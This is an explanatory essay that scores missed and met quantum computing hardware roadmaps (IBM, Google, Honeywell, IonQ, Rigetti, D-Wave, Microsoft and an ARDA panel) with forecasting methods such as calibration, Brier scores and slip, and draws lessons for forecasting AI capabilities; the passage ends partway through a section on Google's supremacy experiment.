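# What missed quantum computing roadmaps teach about forecasting AI capabilities

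## What quantum forecasts predict and how to score them

A quantum computer stores and processes information in quantum systems, such as single trapped atoms or small superconducting circuits, instead of transistors. Physicists proposed such machines in the 1980s, and laboratories and companies now run small ones. Nobody has yet built a large one that does useful work, though people have been predicting its arrival for more than twenty years. In January 2002, a panel of experts met in California to set goals for 2007 and 2012. ARDA, a US government research funder, commissioned the panel's updated plan, *A Quantum Information Science and Technology Roadmap* (2004). Companies, survey organisations and statisticians have since made many more dated predictions, and enough of the dates have passed to check the predictions.

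The record of quantum forecasts matters to people who forecast AI because they also put dates on capabilities that nobody has built, often relying on the people trying to build them. To judge forecasts in either field, we need to know exactly what people predicted and what would count as being wrong.

### Qubits and errors

The unit of quantum information is the qubit. An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1, but a qubit can also be in a superposition, a weighted combination of the two. Measuring it then gives 0 or 1 with probabilities that depend on the weights, which are called amplitudes. Because amplitudes can be negative, two routes to the same result can cancel out, as waves do. Peter Shor's *Polynomial-Time Algorithms for Prime Factorization and Discrete Logarithms on a Quantum Computer* gives a small example. When a particular gate (an elementary operation on qubits) is applied to either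 of two starting states, there is some chance of seeing a certain outcome. When the same gate is applied to a certain superposition of those states, the chance of that outcome is zero. Quantum algorithms use such cancellations to make wrong answers unlikely. They save time by taking fewer steps, not by making each step faster, and most researchers think that only highly structured problems allow this.

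Noise is the main obstacle. Stray electric and magnetic fields disturb qubits, as do small inaccuracies in the laser or microwave pulses that control them. The gate error is the probability that one two-qubit operation fails. Proctor, Blume-Kohout and Baczewski (2026) explain in *The Road to Useful Quantum Computers* that a program applying d layers of gates to n qubits has n × d opportunities to fail, so it will probably fail unless the error rate is far below 1/(n × d). Early machines, with error rates of 1% to 10%, could run programs of about 100 operations at most. The online textbook chapter *Timelines*, which describes the hardware of 2024, puts gate error at around 0.1% to 1%. At 0.1%, a program can have roughly a thousand operations. The useful programs that Proctor and colleagues consider need about a trillion. Engineers hope to bring error rates down to around 0.01%, but running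 those programs through better hardware alone would require rates another eight orders of magnitude lower. Proctor and colleagues know of no qubit technology in which that looks feasible.

Engineers therefore use error correction, which encodes one logical qubit in many physical qubits (the hardware units) and repeatedly checks the group for errors without reading out the information it holds. Each added physical qubit also introduces errors, so the method helps only if the gate error rate is below a certain level, called the error threshold. For the surface code, the best-known scheme, the threshold is a little under 1%.

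*Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* (Google Quantum AI and collaborators, 2024) says that the logical error rate is approximately proportional to (p/t)^((d + 1)/2), where p is the physical error rate, t is the threshold, and d is the code distance, a measure of the code's size. A logical qubit of distance d takes 2d² − 1 physical qubits. If p is half of t, going from distance 3 (17 physical qubits) to distance 5 (49) halves the logical error rate, and going to distance 7 (97) halves it again. If p is twice t, each of these steps doubles it. A qubit count alone is therefore a poor measure of progress, because adding physical qubits makes a logical qubit worse when the physical error rate is above the threshold.

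### Shor's algorithm and RSA-2048

Shor's factoring algorithm, presented in 1994, gave quantum computing its best-known application. Multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but recovering them from the product is, as far as anyone knows, very hard for an ordinary computer. RSA, a widely used encryption system, depends on that difficulty. Each RSA public key contains a number N, the product of two secret primes, and anyone who finds the primes can work out the private key.

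Shor's algorithm factors a number N by finding a repeating pattern in the remainders when successive powers of another number, g, are divided by N. For N = 15 and g = 2, the remainders run 1, 2, 4, 8, 1, 2, 4, 8, so the period is 4. Raising g to half the period gives 2² = 4, and the numbers on either side of 4 are 3 and 5, the factors of 15. Some choices of g fail, in which case the algorithm tries another. No known classical method finds the period in a reasonable time when N is hundreds of digits long. A quantum computer puts the exponents into superposition, computes the remainders, and applies the quantum Fourier transform, which makes the amplitudes cancel except at values that reveal the period. The number of steps grows only polynomially with the length of N. Shor gave no date for a machine that could do this. He warned that imprecise operations and the loss of superposition both get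 worse as a machine grows, so scaling up might "present fundamental difficulties".

RSA-2048, the version in which N has 2048 binary digits, became the standard target. *Timelines* calls it "the perfect benchmark" because one either obtains the key or does not. *Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean* (2026) sets the goal as finding a single nontrivial factor of N, which anyone can check with one division. An ordinary computer is unlikely to get there first. Cook, in *New RSA number factored*, reports that the largest public RSA challenge number factored so far has 862 bits and was factored only in September 2026. The size of the quantum computer needed is less settled, though Gidney (2025), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers*, estimated it at under a million physical qubits.

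Shaw argues in *Q-Day accelerated timeline across wider attack surface* that ECC-256, a system based on elliptic curves, would be broken much earlier than RSA-2048, which makes RSA-2048 the wrong milestone to watch. That is a fair point for a security officer, but RSA-2048 is still the better choice for scoring old predictions because most of the forecasters had it in mind.

### The milestones on the way

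Few predictions concern code-breaking alone. Most concern one of the stages before it:

- More physical qubits. This is the easiest milestone to count and, for the reason above, the easiest to overrate. A committee of the US National Academies, writing in 2018, recommended tracking qubit numbers at a constant gate error.
- Quantum advantage: a quantum computer does a task that no available classical computer can do in practice. The task need not be useful. Older texts call this "quantum supremacy". Google's Sycamore processor was the first to outperform a conventional computer in this way, in 2019, on a specially chosen problem.
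- A working logical qubit, with a lower error rate than the physical qubits in it. Google's Willow chip reached this in 2024. A machine built from neutral atoms showed the same scaling a year later: in *Architectural mechanisms of a universal fault-tolerant quantum computer* (2025), the distance-5 code had 2.14 times less error per round than the distance-3 code.
- Fault tolerance: computing on logical qubits so that errors stay under control however long the computation runs. Storing one logical qubit well is a long way from this.
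- Useful applications. As of February 2026, Proctor and colleagues wrote that quantum computers had yet to solve any scientifically or practically important problem.
- Code-breaking, usually meaning RSA-2048.

The stages need not occur in the order listed. The National Academies committee thought that a useful application might arrive before anyone had demonstrated quantum supremacy. A forecaster can be right about one stage and badly wrong about the next, so each stage needs its own score.

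### Targets and forecasts

Much of the quantum record consists of targets, which are dates or specifications that an organisation aims at, with no probability attached. A forecast states what will happen by when, ideally with a probability. Rob Hyndman and George Athanasopoulos make the same distinction in their textbook section *Forecasting, planning and goals*. They describe a forecast as predicting the future as accurately as the available information allows, and goals as "what you would like to have happen". They add that people too often set goals without forecasting whether those goals are realistic.

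The 2002 panel wanted quantum computers good enough to serve as research test-beds by 2012, and called this "a desired outcome, not a prediction". IBM says in a notice on its quantum roadmap that the information "represents only goals and objectives" and may change.

A missed target is weaker evidence of bad judgement than a missed forecast. A research director might privately give a team a 30% chance of delivering by a certain date, but set that date anyway because a tight deadline gets more out of people. If the team missed it, that wouldn't show bad judgement, because the director already thought a miss was more likely. The ARDA panel reasoned somewhat like this in 2004, when it defended its timeline as challenging enough to stimulate progress. An organisation may also drop a target because its plans have changed, in which case the miss is little evidence of how hard the task was. Neither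 reason would excuse a forecaster who had published a 90% probability for the same date.

Targets still carry some information. The same panel believed its goal was attainable if the field kept up its momentum, which comes close to a conditional forecast. A company that misses most of its dates either judges its own work poorly or does not mean the dates as estimates. Either way, a customer should allow for a delay beyond the next date, and the size of past delays is a sensible guide to how much.

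Forecasts vary in precision. The National Academies committee called it "highly unexpected" that anyone would build a machine able to break RSA-2048 within a decade. To score that forecast, someone would have to guess what probability "highly unexpected" meant. Mosca and Piani (2025) report numerical estimates in *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*. The 26 experts in their survey put the chance of a code-breaking quantum computer within ten years at 28% to 49%.

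### How to score a forecast

Scoring a prediction requires a resolution criterion, the rule that decides whether the event has happened. Small differences in its wording can change the result. The survey in the Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024* (2024) asked about a machine that breaks RSA-2048 within 24 hours, so a machine that took three days would find the factors but fail the criterion. It is harder to set a criterion for quantum advantage, because a claim lapses if someone later finds a better classical method for the same task.

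Once the outcomes are known, we can check a forecaster's calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events occur. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of many events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. The Brier score, which rates each prediction separately, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

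A hypothetical forecaster gives each of ten quantum milestones a 70% chance of happening by its deadline, and four of them do. Each of the four scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09, and each of the six misses scores (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49. The average is (4 × 0.09 + 6 × 0.49)/10 = 0.33, which is worse than the 0.25 for saying 50% throughout. If seven milestones had happened, as the forecaster expected, the score would have been 0.21. If the forecaster had said 40% each time, matching the share that happened, it would have been 0.24. Overconfidence therefore accounts for 0.09 of the 0.33, and the other 0.24 comes from not knowing which four would succeed.

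If the ten milestones were independent and the forecaster's 70% was right for each, four or fewer would succeed only about 5% of the time. But quantum milestones are not independent. If gate errors stay high, they can hold back the logical qubit, fault tolerance and the useful application together, so ten misses may reflect a single mistake. A run of failures in one field is therefore weaker evidence against a forecaster than it would be if the milestones were independent.

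The Brier score also doesn't measure how late a milestone was. Slip measures this delay, from the predicted date to the date of achievement. A processor promised for 2020 and delivered in 2023 has a slip of three years, but its Brier score would be the same if it had never appeared. The final slip is unknown for milestones that haven't been reached. A machine promised for 2020 and still missing at the end of 2026 has a slip of at least six years. Averaging only over the milestones that did arrive leaves out the worst cases and makes the delays look shorter than they are.

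### Two traps in a record of predictions

Anyone who collects old predictions from memory will mostly recall spectacular failures. People write for years about a company that promised a million qubits and didn't deliver, but rarely about a modest prediction that came true on time. Some correct predictions leave no event to report, such as the National Academies committee's, which will have been right if no code-breaking machine appears by 2028. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem in question sets that researchers build from old news reports, since news favours events that happened over those that, unsurprisingly, didn't.

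The remedy is to choose the predictors before looking at the outcomes. Karnofsky (2022), in *The track record of futurists seems ... fine*, had researchers score the nonfiction predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Karnofsky picked these three partly because they weren't famous for having been right, and concluded that they "weren't great, but weren't terrible either". Luu, in *Futurist predictions*, started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and found their overall record quite bad, as summarized in *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy*. The two reviews disagree even though both chose their samples by a stated rule, so careful sampling does not settle how accurate futurists are. For quantum computing, the equivalent is to score every entry in each roadmap or survey, including the dull ones.

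The second trap is to judge only the deadlines that have passed. Suppose that in 2015 five experts had predicted the year of the first code-breaking quantum computer as 2020, 2025, 2030, 2035 and 2040. At the end of 2026, only the first two forecasts can be scored. Both were too early, so the record looks uniformly over-optimistic, even though the middle forecast of 2030 may turn out to be exactly right. Real roadmaps also contain dates that can't be scored yet, such as IBM's targets of 2029 for a fault-tolerant machine called Starling and 2033 or later for a larger one called Blue Jay.

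The distortion can also run the other way. Paleka and colleagues imagine a time traveller from 2035 who asks whether humans will find alien life before 2040. If the answer is already known in 2035, it must be yes, because only a discovery could settle the question before 2040. Charles Dillon found a real example on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, in *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions*. Of 41 questions asking when some AI event would happen, 7 had resolved, and 6 of those 7 events had come earlier than predicted. Such questions close when the event happens, so early events enter the record first, which could make it look as if the forecasters had badly underestimated AI.

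To get around this, Dillon went back to all 41 questions, including the open ones, and checked what chance the forecasters had given each event of happening by then. Of the 5 events they had given at least a 75% chance, 2 had happened. So had 1 of the 2 events between 50% and 75%, and 1 of the 4 between 25% and 50%. Even at the lowest probability in each band, the forecasters should have expected nearly 6 of these 11 events to have happened, but only 4 had. By this measure they had expected progress slightly too early, whereas the earlier result had suggested they expected it too late. Dillon put little weight on this reversal because the sample was small and one of the high-probability questions should perhaps have counted as a success.

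## Hardware roadmaps from expert panels and companies

The oldest targets in the record come from ARDA's expert panel, which met in California in January 2002. The panel wanted an experiment by 2007 that would encode one qubit into a logical qubit, correct its errors repeatedly, and transfer its state with high fidelity to a different set of physical qubits. It expected this to take about ten physical qubits. By 2012, it wanted a concatenated error-correcting code running on about 50 physical qubits. Concatenation nests one code inside another, so that each qubit of the outer code is itself a logical qubit of the inner one. If the inner code turns an error rate p into roughly cp², where c is a constant, the outer code turns that into c(cp²)² = c³p⁴, which is far smaller when p is well below 1/c.

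### The panel's goals for 2007 and 2012

The two dates are targets, but the panel also made a forecast in the same document. It wrote that it was "realistic to predict" that small-scale fault tolerance could be achieved within a decade. The word "could" makes this forecast tentative.

The panel reported that most of the comments it received from people in the field put the goals in the "ambitious yet attainable" category. It considered a more advanced goal for 2012 but decided against it because that would have meant picking a favourite technology too early, when most of the field was still working with single qubits.

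Experimenters reached the 2007 goal in stages. In 2011, Philipp Schindler and colleagues at the University of Innsbruck ran up to three rounds of error correction on a qubit encoded in three trapped ions. Their code fixed phase flips, which change the sign of an amplitude, but not bit flips, which swap 0 and 1. In 2021, Ciaran Ryan-Anderson and colleagues at Honeywell repeatedly corrected both kinds of error on a machine with ten qubits, the number the panel had guessed. In 2024 the same group, by then part of Quantinuum, transferred a logical qubit's state to another set of ions with a fidelity of about 97%.

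The delay is therefore 4, 14 or 17 years, depending on how much of the goal we require. Four years understates the delay, because a code that does not correct bit flips would not protect a real computation. Fourteen years is fair for the error correction alone, and 17 for everything the panel listed.

It is harder to say when the 2012 goal was met because most of the field took a different approach. Many groups adopted the surface code, which gains protection by growing larger rather than by nesting one code inside another. Taken literally, the goal requires only a concatenated code, such as Shor's nine-qubit code, which combines two three-qubit codes. Nhung Nguyen and colleagues at the University of Maryland encoded it in trapped ions in 2021. But the panel wanted much more, describing several logical qubits going through all the operations that fault tolerance requires in order to run a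 simple instance of a relevant algorithm.

Dolev Bluvstein and colleagues at Harvard came closer in December 2023, when they ran algorithms on up to 48 logical qubits made from neutral atoms. Their largest runs used codes that detected errors but didn't correct them, so they had to discard the runs where errors were detected. The group's 2025 machine, whose error scaling the previous section described, combined repeated correction with logical operations. On this fuller reading, the target slipped by 11 to 13 years, though a scorer who insisted on the word "concatenated" could still dispute that estimate.

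The panel seems to have misjudged when the first goal would be met more than how long the second would take after that. It allowed five years between the two and thought that any technology that met the first would have the second within reach. After the Honeywell team did full repeated error correction, experiments resembling the second goal, set for 2012, followed within two to four years.

### The National Academies' judgement of 2018

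A later US panel report, the National Academies' *Quantum Computing* (2019), was more cautious. It declined to predict when a large quantum computer would arrive, though it doubted that anyone would break RSA-2048 by 2028.

It started from a machine with about 24 qubits and a gate error of 5%. It estimated that reaching a code-breaking machine would take roughly 16 doublings of the number of qubits and 9 halvings of the error rate, which gives about 1.6 million qubits with a gate error of 0.01%. Even at one doubling a year, which was faster than the long-run trend, 16 doublings would take until 2034.

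People who had directed very large engineering projects also told the committee that such projects take at least 8 to 10 years or so from a final design. No organisation had published a design for a large fault-tolerant machine by mid-2018, so a builder would have had to settle on one almost immediately to finish by 2028. This argument does not depend on how fast qubit numbers grow, so the committee's judgement is more robust than one based on extrapolation alone.

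As of early December 2026, nobody has built a code-breaking quantum computer, and the period covered by the committee's judgement has about two years left. IBM's plans for 2027 and 2028 involve about a thousand usable qubits. PsiQuantum's plan for a machine with a million physical qubits in 2027 is the hardest to reconcile with the judgement. Gidney estimates that breaking RSA-2048 would take fewer than a million physical qubits, so PsiQuantum could put the judgement at risk if it delivered on time and its qubits were good enough.

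The committee's nearer-term expectations have been fairly accurate. It thought that machines whose error-corrected qubits outperformed their physical qubits were likely by the early 2020s. Google's Willow chip did this in 2024, about a year late if "early 2020s" ends with 2023. The committee also reported an expectation of quantum supremacy by the early 2020s, and Google announced it in 2019. These forecasts were easier to make than the 2002 panel's because they looked only a few years ahead, and several groups were already building the machines in question.

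### IBM's qubit counts

IBM has published a long series of dated targets. In September 2020, when its largest chip had 65 qubits, IBM (2020) promised chips with 127 qubits in 2021 (Eagle), 433 in 2022 (Osprey) and 1,121 in 2023 (Condor), a seventeenfold increase in three years. All three chips came on time. StatNano (2022) dated Eagle to 2021 and Osprey to 9 November 2022, and IBM introduced Condor in December 2023.

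IBM had also called Condor a milestone that would mark "our ability to implement error correction", and had said it would keep lowering two-qubit errors along the way. When the chip arrived, IBM's *The hardware and software for the era of quantum utility is here* (2023) described Condor's performance as comparable to Osprey's and presented the much smaller 133-qubit Heron as the company's highest-performing processor. Heron performed three to five times better than Eagle.

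Whether IBM's 2020 roadmap counts as accurate depends on the resolution criterion. Its qubit counts were right all three times, but it was wrong about what Condor would make possible. IBM now plans to do that work with later chips.

In the same 2023 announcement, IBM switched its roadmap targets to gate counts, meaning how many operations a processor could run in one program with acceptable accuracy. Heron was to reach 5,000 gates in 2024, and IBM announced in November 2024 that it had. Starling was to run 100 million gates on 200 error-corrected qubits in 2029, and Blue Jay a billion gates on 2,000 qubits by 2033.

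This was a better measure of progress than a qubit count, but it also took attention away from a qubit target that IBM was about to miss. The published documents don't show which of these mattered more to the company.

### The 4,158-qubit target and its replacements

IBM set this target in May 2022, when it extended its roadmap to 2025. insideHPC reported in *IBM Quantum Promises 4,000-Qubit Processor in 2025, Envisions ‘Quantum-Centric Supercomputing’* (2022) that IBM would link three 1,386-qubit Kookaburra processors into one 4,158-qubit processor. The Quantum Insider explained in *IBM’s Latest Roadmap Shows Path to Deliver 4,000+ Qubit System* (2022) that short-range couplers would make neighbouring chips behave like a single larger chip, and communication links would connect clusters of chips.

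IBM planned two intermediate chips for 2024. *IBM announces expanded Quantum Roadmap* (Inside Quantum Technology, 2022) lists them as the 408-qubit Crossbill and the 462-qubit Flamingo. *IBM Updates Quantum Roadmap for Scalabity, Modularity, K-level Qubit Counts* (Tom's Hardware) gives Flamingo 1,386 qubits, which is three times 462 and presumably the total for three linked chips.

The names survived but the specifications did not:

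- In 2023, IBM assigned Crossbill, Flamingo and Kookaburra to demonstrating three kinds of coupler.
- By 2024, IBM (2024) had shown the Crossbill and Flamingo couplers and described Kookaburra as a "concept", with work on its couplers planned for 2025 and 2026. These couplers join distant qubits on the same chip, which IBM's chosen error-correcting code requires.
- In June 2025, IBM (2025) gave the coupler test to a new chip, Loon, due that year. Kookaburra became a 2026 processor that would store and process encoded information.
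- IBM's current roadmap describes Kookaburra as a single module containing a logical processing unit and a quantum memory.

IBM therefore did not deliver the 4,158-qubit machine in 2025. Its new processors that year were Loon, with 112 qubits, and Nighthawk, with 120. Anyone who checked only whether a chip called Kookaburra appeared by 2026 would record a delay of a year at most, but the machine IBM described in 2022 no longer has a planned delivery date.

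How late IBM will be in meeting the target it set in 2022 may depend on what counts as a qubit. In November 2026, IBM announced a processor called Nighthawk r3 with 520 programmable qubits, which a program can use directly. Gibson (2026) reports in *IBM's Quantum Nighthawk adds speed and quality* that the chip will have 2,034 physical qubits in total and that IBM plans to link two of these chips in 2027. The linked pair would have 1,040 programmable qubits, a quarter of that target, but 4,068 physical qubits, only 90 short of it. IBM presumably meant usable qubits in 2022, so the lower figure is the fair comparison, but a company that wanted to claim success could count physical qubits instead.

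IBM has also revised its 2027 plan before the deadline. Holwerda (2026), in *IBM to offer access to a dual-processor quantum system in 2027*, quotes an Ars Technica report that IBM now intends to link two Nighthawk processors instead of nine. Each chip will be larger, so the planned total number of qubits stays about the same. This mild redefinition doesn't affect a customer who wants a thousand qubits, but it makes the target an easier test of IBM's progress in linking chips.

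Several of the newer targets have gone well. IBM launched Loon on 12 November 2025, within its target year, as SiliconANGLE reported in *IBM unveils Loon and Nighthawk, next-generation processors for scalable, fault-tolerant quantum computing* (2025). But Loon is a test chip, not a working memory. IBM's Oliver Dial warned in Live Science's *IBM unveils two new quantum processors* that "yield may be low at first", because a fault-tolerant memory would need more than a hundred copies of each feature to work extremely well.

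Nighthawk's gate target is a clearer success. *IBM Introduces Next-Generation Quantum Processors and Breakthrough Software for Fault-Tolerant Computing*, published by I-Connect007, reported a goal of up to 7,500 gates by the end of 2026. Nighthawk r2 passed that figure in September, on 120 qubits.

### Google and the makers of trapped-ion machines

Google's roadmap has six milestones, the last being a large error-corrected computer with a million physical qubits. Google dated the second, a prototype logical qubit, to 2023 and announced success in February of that year, reporting that a distance-5 surface code had an error rate of 2.914% per cycle, against an average of 3.028% for distance-3 codes. The larger code's error rate was only about 4% lower, and Google compared it with smaller codes, not single physical qubits. Google met the target, but a stricter criterion would move the date to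 2024.

Google's next milestone is a long-lived logical qubit with an error rate of one in a million. Its roadmap originally called for about a thousand physical qubits and gave the date as "2025+", which can't be missed because it has no end point. Quantum Computing Report (2024) noted that Google raised the specification to 1,500 qubits after the Willow result. A distance-27 surface code takes 2 × 27² − 1 = 1,457 physical qubits, so the new number looks like a calculation from measured error rates, which would make the target more credible, though it is also harder to build. In 2021 Google also set 2029 as its date for a useful error-corrected computer, and that deadline has not yet passed.

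In March 2020 Honeywell made one of the most successful long-range pledges in the field, promising to multiply the quantum volume of its machines by ten every year for five years. A machine has a quantum volume of 2ⁿ if it passes a test that runs random programs with n qubits and n layers of gates. Honeywell's machine scored 64, or 2⁶, in June 2020, so meeting the pledge meant reaching 6.4 million by June 2025. Quantinuum, which had taken over the work, reported 2²³, or about 8.4 million, in May 2025. Some of the yearly increases came a few weeks or months late.

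Quantum volume's exponential scale makes this sound more dramatic than it was. A tenfold rise takes only about 3.3 more qubits and 3.3 more layers, since 2^3.3 is about 10. Over five years, the largest program that passed grew from 6 qubits and 6 layers to 23 of each. That was real progress, and it included lower error rates, which a qubit count doesn't measure. It was also a goal that a team could work toward steadily by improving the machines it already had.

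IonQ, which also builds trapped-ion machines, chose a related measure and later changed its definition. In its December 2020 roadmap, the company promised 64 "algorithmic qubits" by 2025 and 1,024 by 2028. At the time, the number of algorithmic qubits was in effect the n in a quantum volume of 2ⁿ. In 2022 IonQ switched to a set of test programs resembling applications and allowed some error mitigation in the scoring. It announced 64 algorithmic qubits on the new measure in September 2025, three months early. Meeting the target under the old definition would have required a quantum volume of 2⁶⁴, and no company had reported anything near that. Quantinuum, a competitor, had argued in 2024 that the new measure overstated the performance of the machines it was used to rate.

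IonQ's error-correction target fared worse. Quantum Computing Report lists a July 2024 goal of 99.999% fidelity for logical two-qubit gates by 2025. The best gate IonQ announced in 2025 was a physical one with 99.99% fidelity, so its error rate was ten times the target.

### Rigetti, D-Wave and Microsoft

Rigetti, a maker of superconducting chips, badly missed a target for its number of qubits. In August 2018 its founder, Chad Rigetti, announced that the company would build and deploy a 128-qubit system within twelve months. It had previously offered a 19-qubit chip. Rigetti reached 80 qubits in late 2021 by joining two 40-qubit chips, and its newest processor at the end of 2024, more than five years after the deadline, had 84.

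D-Wave sells quantum annealers, in which the qubits settle into a low-energy state that represents a good solution to an optimisation problem. Annealers do not run programs made of gates, so their qubit counts are not comparable with IBM's. In 2007, after showing a 16-qubit machine, D-Wave aimed for 1,024 qubits by the end of 2008. It released a machine of about that size in August 2015, more than six years late. In 2021 it announced Advantage2, a system with more than 7,000 qubits planned for 2023 or 2024. The full machine went on sale in May 2025 with about 4,400 qubits.

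Microsoft bet on topological qubits, which nobody had yet made. They would store information in a collective state of a material, so a disturbance at any one point could not easily corrupt it. If that worked, the company would need far fewer physical qubits for error correction. In March 2018 Julie Love, then a Microsoft director, told the BBC that the company would have a commercial quantum computer within five years.

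The commercial machine that Love described did not arrive by 2023. In 2021, researchers retracted their prominent 2018 paper supporting Microsoft's topological approach. Microsoft announced a chip with topological qubits in February 2025, but *Nature*'s editors noted in the accompanying paper's peer-review file that its results were not evidence for the states those qubits depend on. Several physicists dispute Microsoft's interpretation.

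### The scores side by side

The table below gives the position in early December 2026. "Open" means that the deadline has not passed.

| Issuer | Issued | Target | Due | Outcome | Slip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARDA panel | 2002 | Repeated correction and transfer of one logical qubit | 2007 | One error type 2011; both types 2021; transfer 2024 | 4, 14 or 17 years |
| ARDA panel | 2002 | Concatenated code, about 50 qubits | 2012 | Nine-qubit code 2021; algorithms on many logical qubits 2023–2025 | 9 to 13 years |
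| D-Wave | 2007 | 1,024 annealing qubits | 2008 | August 2015 | Over 6 years |
| Microsoft | 2018 | Commercial quantum computer using topological qubits | 2023 | Qubit announced 2025, disputed; no commercial machine by then | At least 2 years |
| Rigetti | 2018 | 128 qubits | August 2019 | 84 qubits at end of 2024 | Over 5 years |
| National Academies | 2018 | Error correction that improves on physical qubits | Early 2020s | 2024 | About 1 year |
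| National Academies | 2018 | No machine able to break RSA-2048 | 2028 | None so far | Open |
| Honeywell | 2020 | Quantum volume up tenfold a year for five years | 2025 | Final level reached May 2025 | None |
| IBM | 2020 | 127 qubits | 2021 | 2021 | None |
| IBM | 2020 | 433 qubits | 2022 | November 2022 | None |
| IBM | 2020 | 1,121 qubits | 2023 | December 2023 | None |
| IBM | 2020 | Condor to mark ability to implement error correction | 2023 | Performed like the 433-qubit chip | At least 2 years |
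| Google | About 2020 | Prototype logical qubit | 2023 | February 2023, by a small margin | None |
| IonQ | 2020 | 64 algorithmic qubits | 2025 | September 2025, on a changed measure | None, or missed |
| Google | 2021 | Useful error-corrected computer | 2029 | Milestones continue | Open |
| D-Wave | 2021 | Over 7,000 annealing qubits | 2023–2024 | About 4,400 in May 2025 | Size not reached by then |
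| IBM | 2022 | 4,158 linked qubits | 2025 | Redefined | At least 1 year |
| IBM | 2023 | 5,000 gates | 2024 | November 2024 | None |
| IBM | 2023 | 100 million gates on 200 logical qubits | 2029 | Date unchanged | Open |
| QuEra | 2024 | 100 logical qubits | 2026 | Deadline is the end of December | Open |
| PsiQuantum | 2024 | One million physical qubits | 2027 | Under development | Open |
| IonQ | 2024 | 99.999% logical two-qubit gates | 2025 | 99.99% physical gate | At least 1 year |
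| IBM | 2025 | Loon test chip | 2025 | November 2025 | None |
| IBM | 2025 | 7,500 gates | 2026 | September 2026 | None |
| IBM | 2025 | Kookaburra module | 2026 | Deadline is the end of December | Open |

Issuers met three of the seven physical-qubit targets in the table that have fallen due, all from the same IBM roadmap. Of the six error-correction targets that have fallen due, Google met one on time and the National Academies committee was off by about a year on another. People who follow the field often observe that companies meet their qubit counts while error correction slips. This pattern is weaker across the whole table than in IBM's record, where Condor had the promised number of qubits but not the promised capability.

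With so few cases, three out of seven differs little from one or two out of six. The success of targets for the performance of existing machines stands out more. IBM met both of its gate targets, Honeywell's successors reached the promised quantum volume, and IonQ reached 64 algorithmic qubits if we accept the new definition.

A better dividing line may be whether the target called for more of something the issuer could already make. In 2021, 2022 and 2023, IBM was enlarging a kind of chip it knew how to build, and it never planned to increase the qubit count more than about 3.5-fold in a year. Rigetti aimed for a nearly sevenfold increase in a year, and D-Wave for a 64-fold increase in under two. IBM's later 4,158-qubit target required slower growth, less than fourfold over two years, but it depended on linking chips in ways the company had not yet demonstrated. Most error-correction targets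 fall on the difficult side of this line because, until recently, nobody had a good logical qubit to improve.

This explanation came after the results, so it needs to be tested on new ones. If it is right, we should expect trouble with Kookaburra and with QuEra's 100 logical qubits, and less trouble with the 10,000 gates planned for a single Nighthawk r3.

The sample also leans towards famous failures, such as Rigetti's and Microsoft's. IBM's 2020 roadmap is a fairer test because the table includes every chip for which the roadmap gave a qubit count and a date. The 2024 roadmaps will provide another, since Quantum Computing Report listed thirteen companies that issued or revised plans that year, before anyone knew how those plans would turn out.

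### Where the roadmaps stand at the end of 2026

QuEra's target is among the first of that group to fall due. Quantum Computing Report's summary lists it as 100 logical qubits by 2026 without an error rate, so whether QuEra meets it could depend on what counts as a logical qubit. In November 2025 Quantinuum reported 94 logical qubits on a machine with only 98 physical ones, using a code that detects errors but cannot correct them. A target of 100 is modest if such qubits count, but very demanding if each must correct errors and outperform the physical qubits it is built from.

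IBM's 2029 date for Starling has not moved since 2023. IBM (2026) repeated it in August, when it cooled two connected refrigeration modules to below 15 millikelvin. EconoTimes, in *IBM Targets 2029 Starling System With About 200 Logical Qubits*, reported the same date in late November. IBM's hardware design has changed a good deal, however. In 2020, IBM imagined refrigerators holding a million qubits each. It now expects each module to hold thousands when Starling arrives, with direct links between the chips.

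Those links do not yet meet IBM's own target. In 2026 the company connected Nighthawk processors and transferred quantum states between them with 99.3% fidelity. The target is 99.9%, so the error has to fall by a factor of seven. Kookaburra is supposed to show a working logical module by the end of December 2026, and a 2027 processor called Cockatoo is supposed to entangle two such modules. Whether IBM meets these milestones will be better evidence about the 2029 date than another announcement that the date is unchanged.

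In October 2026, IBM also entered the third stage of a programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which independent experts test whether a company can build a fault-tolerant quantum computer (IBM, 2026). Its selection is some evidence that the plan is serious, but not a finding that IBM will finish on time.

Several companies have targets for 2028. IBM plans Nighthawk systems that run 15,000 gates on up to 1,080 qubits, and wants to entangle fault-tolerant modules. Infleqtion, which builds machines from neutral atoms, plans more than 100 logical qubits from 40,000 physical ones, a ratio of about 400 to 1. Pasqal, another neutral-atom company, aims for 128 logical qubits in 2028 or later. IonQ's 2020 roadmap targets 1,024 algorithmic qubits in 2028. IBM's and Infleqtion's machines would still be far smaller than the one Gidney estimates is needed to break RSA-2048, so both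 companies could meet their targets without contradicting the National Academies committee.

NEC, the Japanese technology company whose researchers made an early superconducting qubit in 1999, has stopped trying to build a quantum computer, three years after it talked about accelerating its investment. *Practical quantum computers are over a decade away, says NEC* (Cooter, 2026) cites a September report in the newspaper The Mainichi that company sources expected a practical machine to take at least another decade and saw little prospect of making money from it. NEC will continue its research into quantum technology.

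NEC's estimate has some value because a withdrawing company has less reason to promise an early date. But it also has a reason to make the goal sound distant, and the same report described NEC as behind Fujitsu and Hitachi. Its withdrawal is better evidence about the cost of continuing to compete than about whether the leaders will meet their 2029 targets.

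## Predictions that quantum computers would be useful

Most roadmap targets describe the machine itself, but forecasters have also predicted when quantum computers would become useful. Those dates are harder to get right because a useful quantum computer has to outperform ordinary computers, which keep improving too. A prediction of a useful quantum computer by 2022 could fail even if the builders delivered exactly the machine they promised, because a programmer might have found a faster method that runs on rented graphics chips.

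### Google's supremacy experiment

Google started with the easiest goal, which was to outperform classical computers on a task that need not be useful. In early 2017 it aimed to demonstrate this quantum supremacy, an older name for quantum advantage, by the end of the year. Scientific American's *Quantum Computers Ready to Leap Out of the Lab in 2017* reported that Google and Microsoft had both set "challenging goals for this year". Google announced success in October 2019, nearly two years late.

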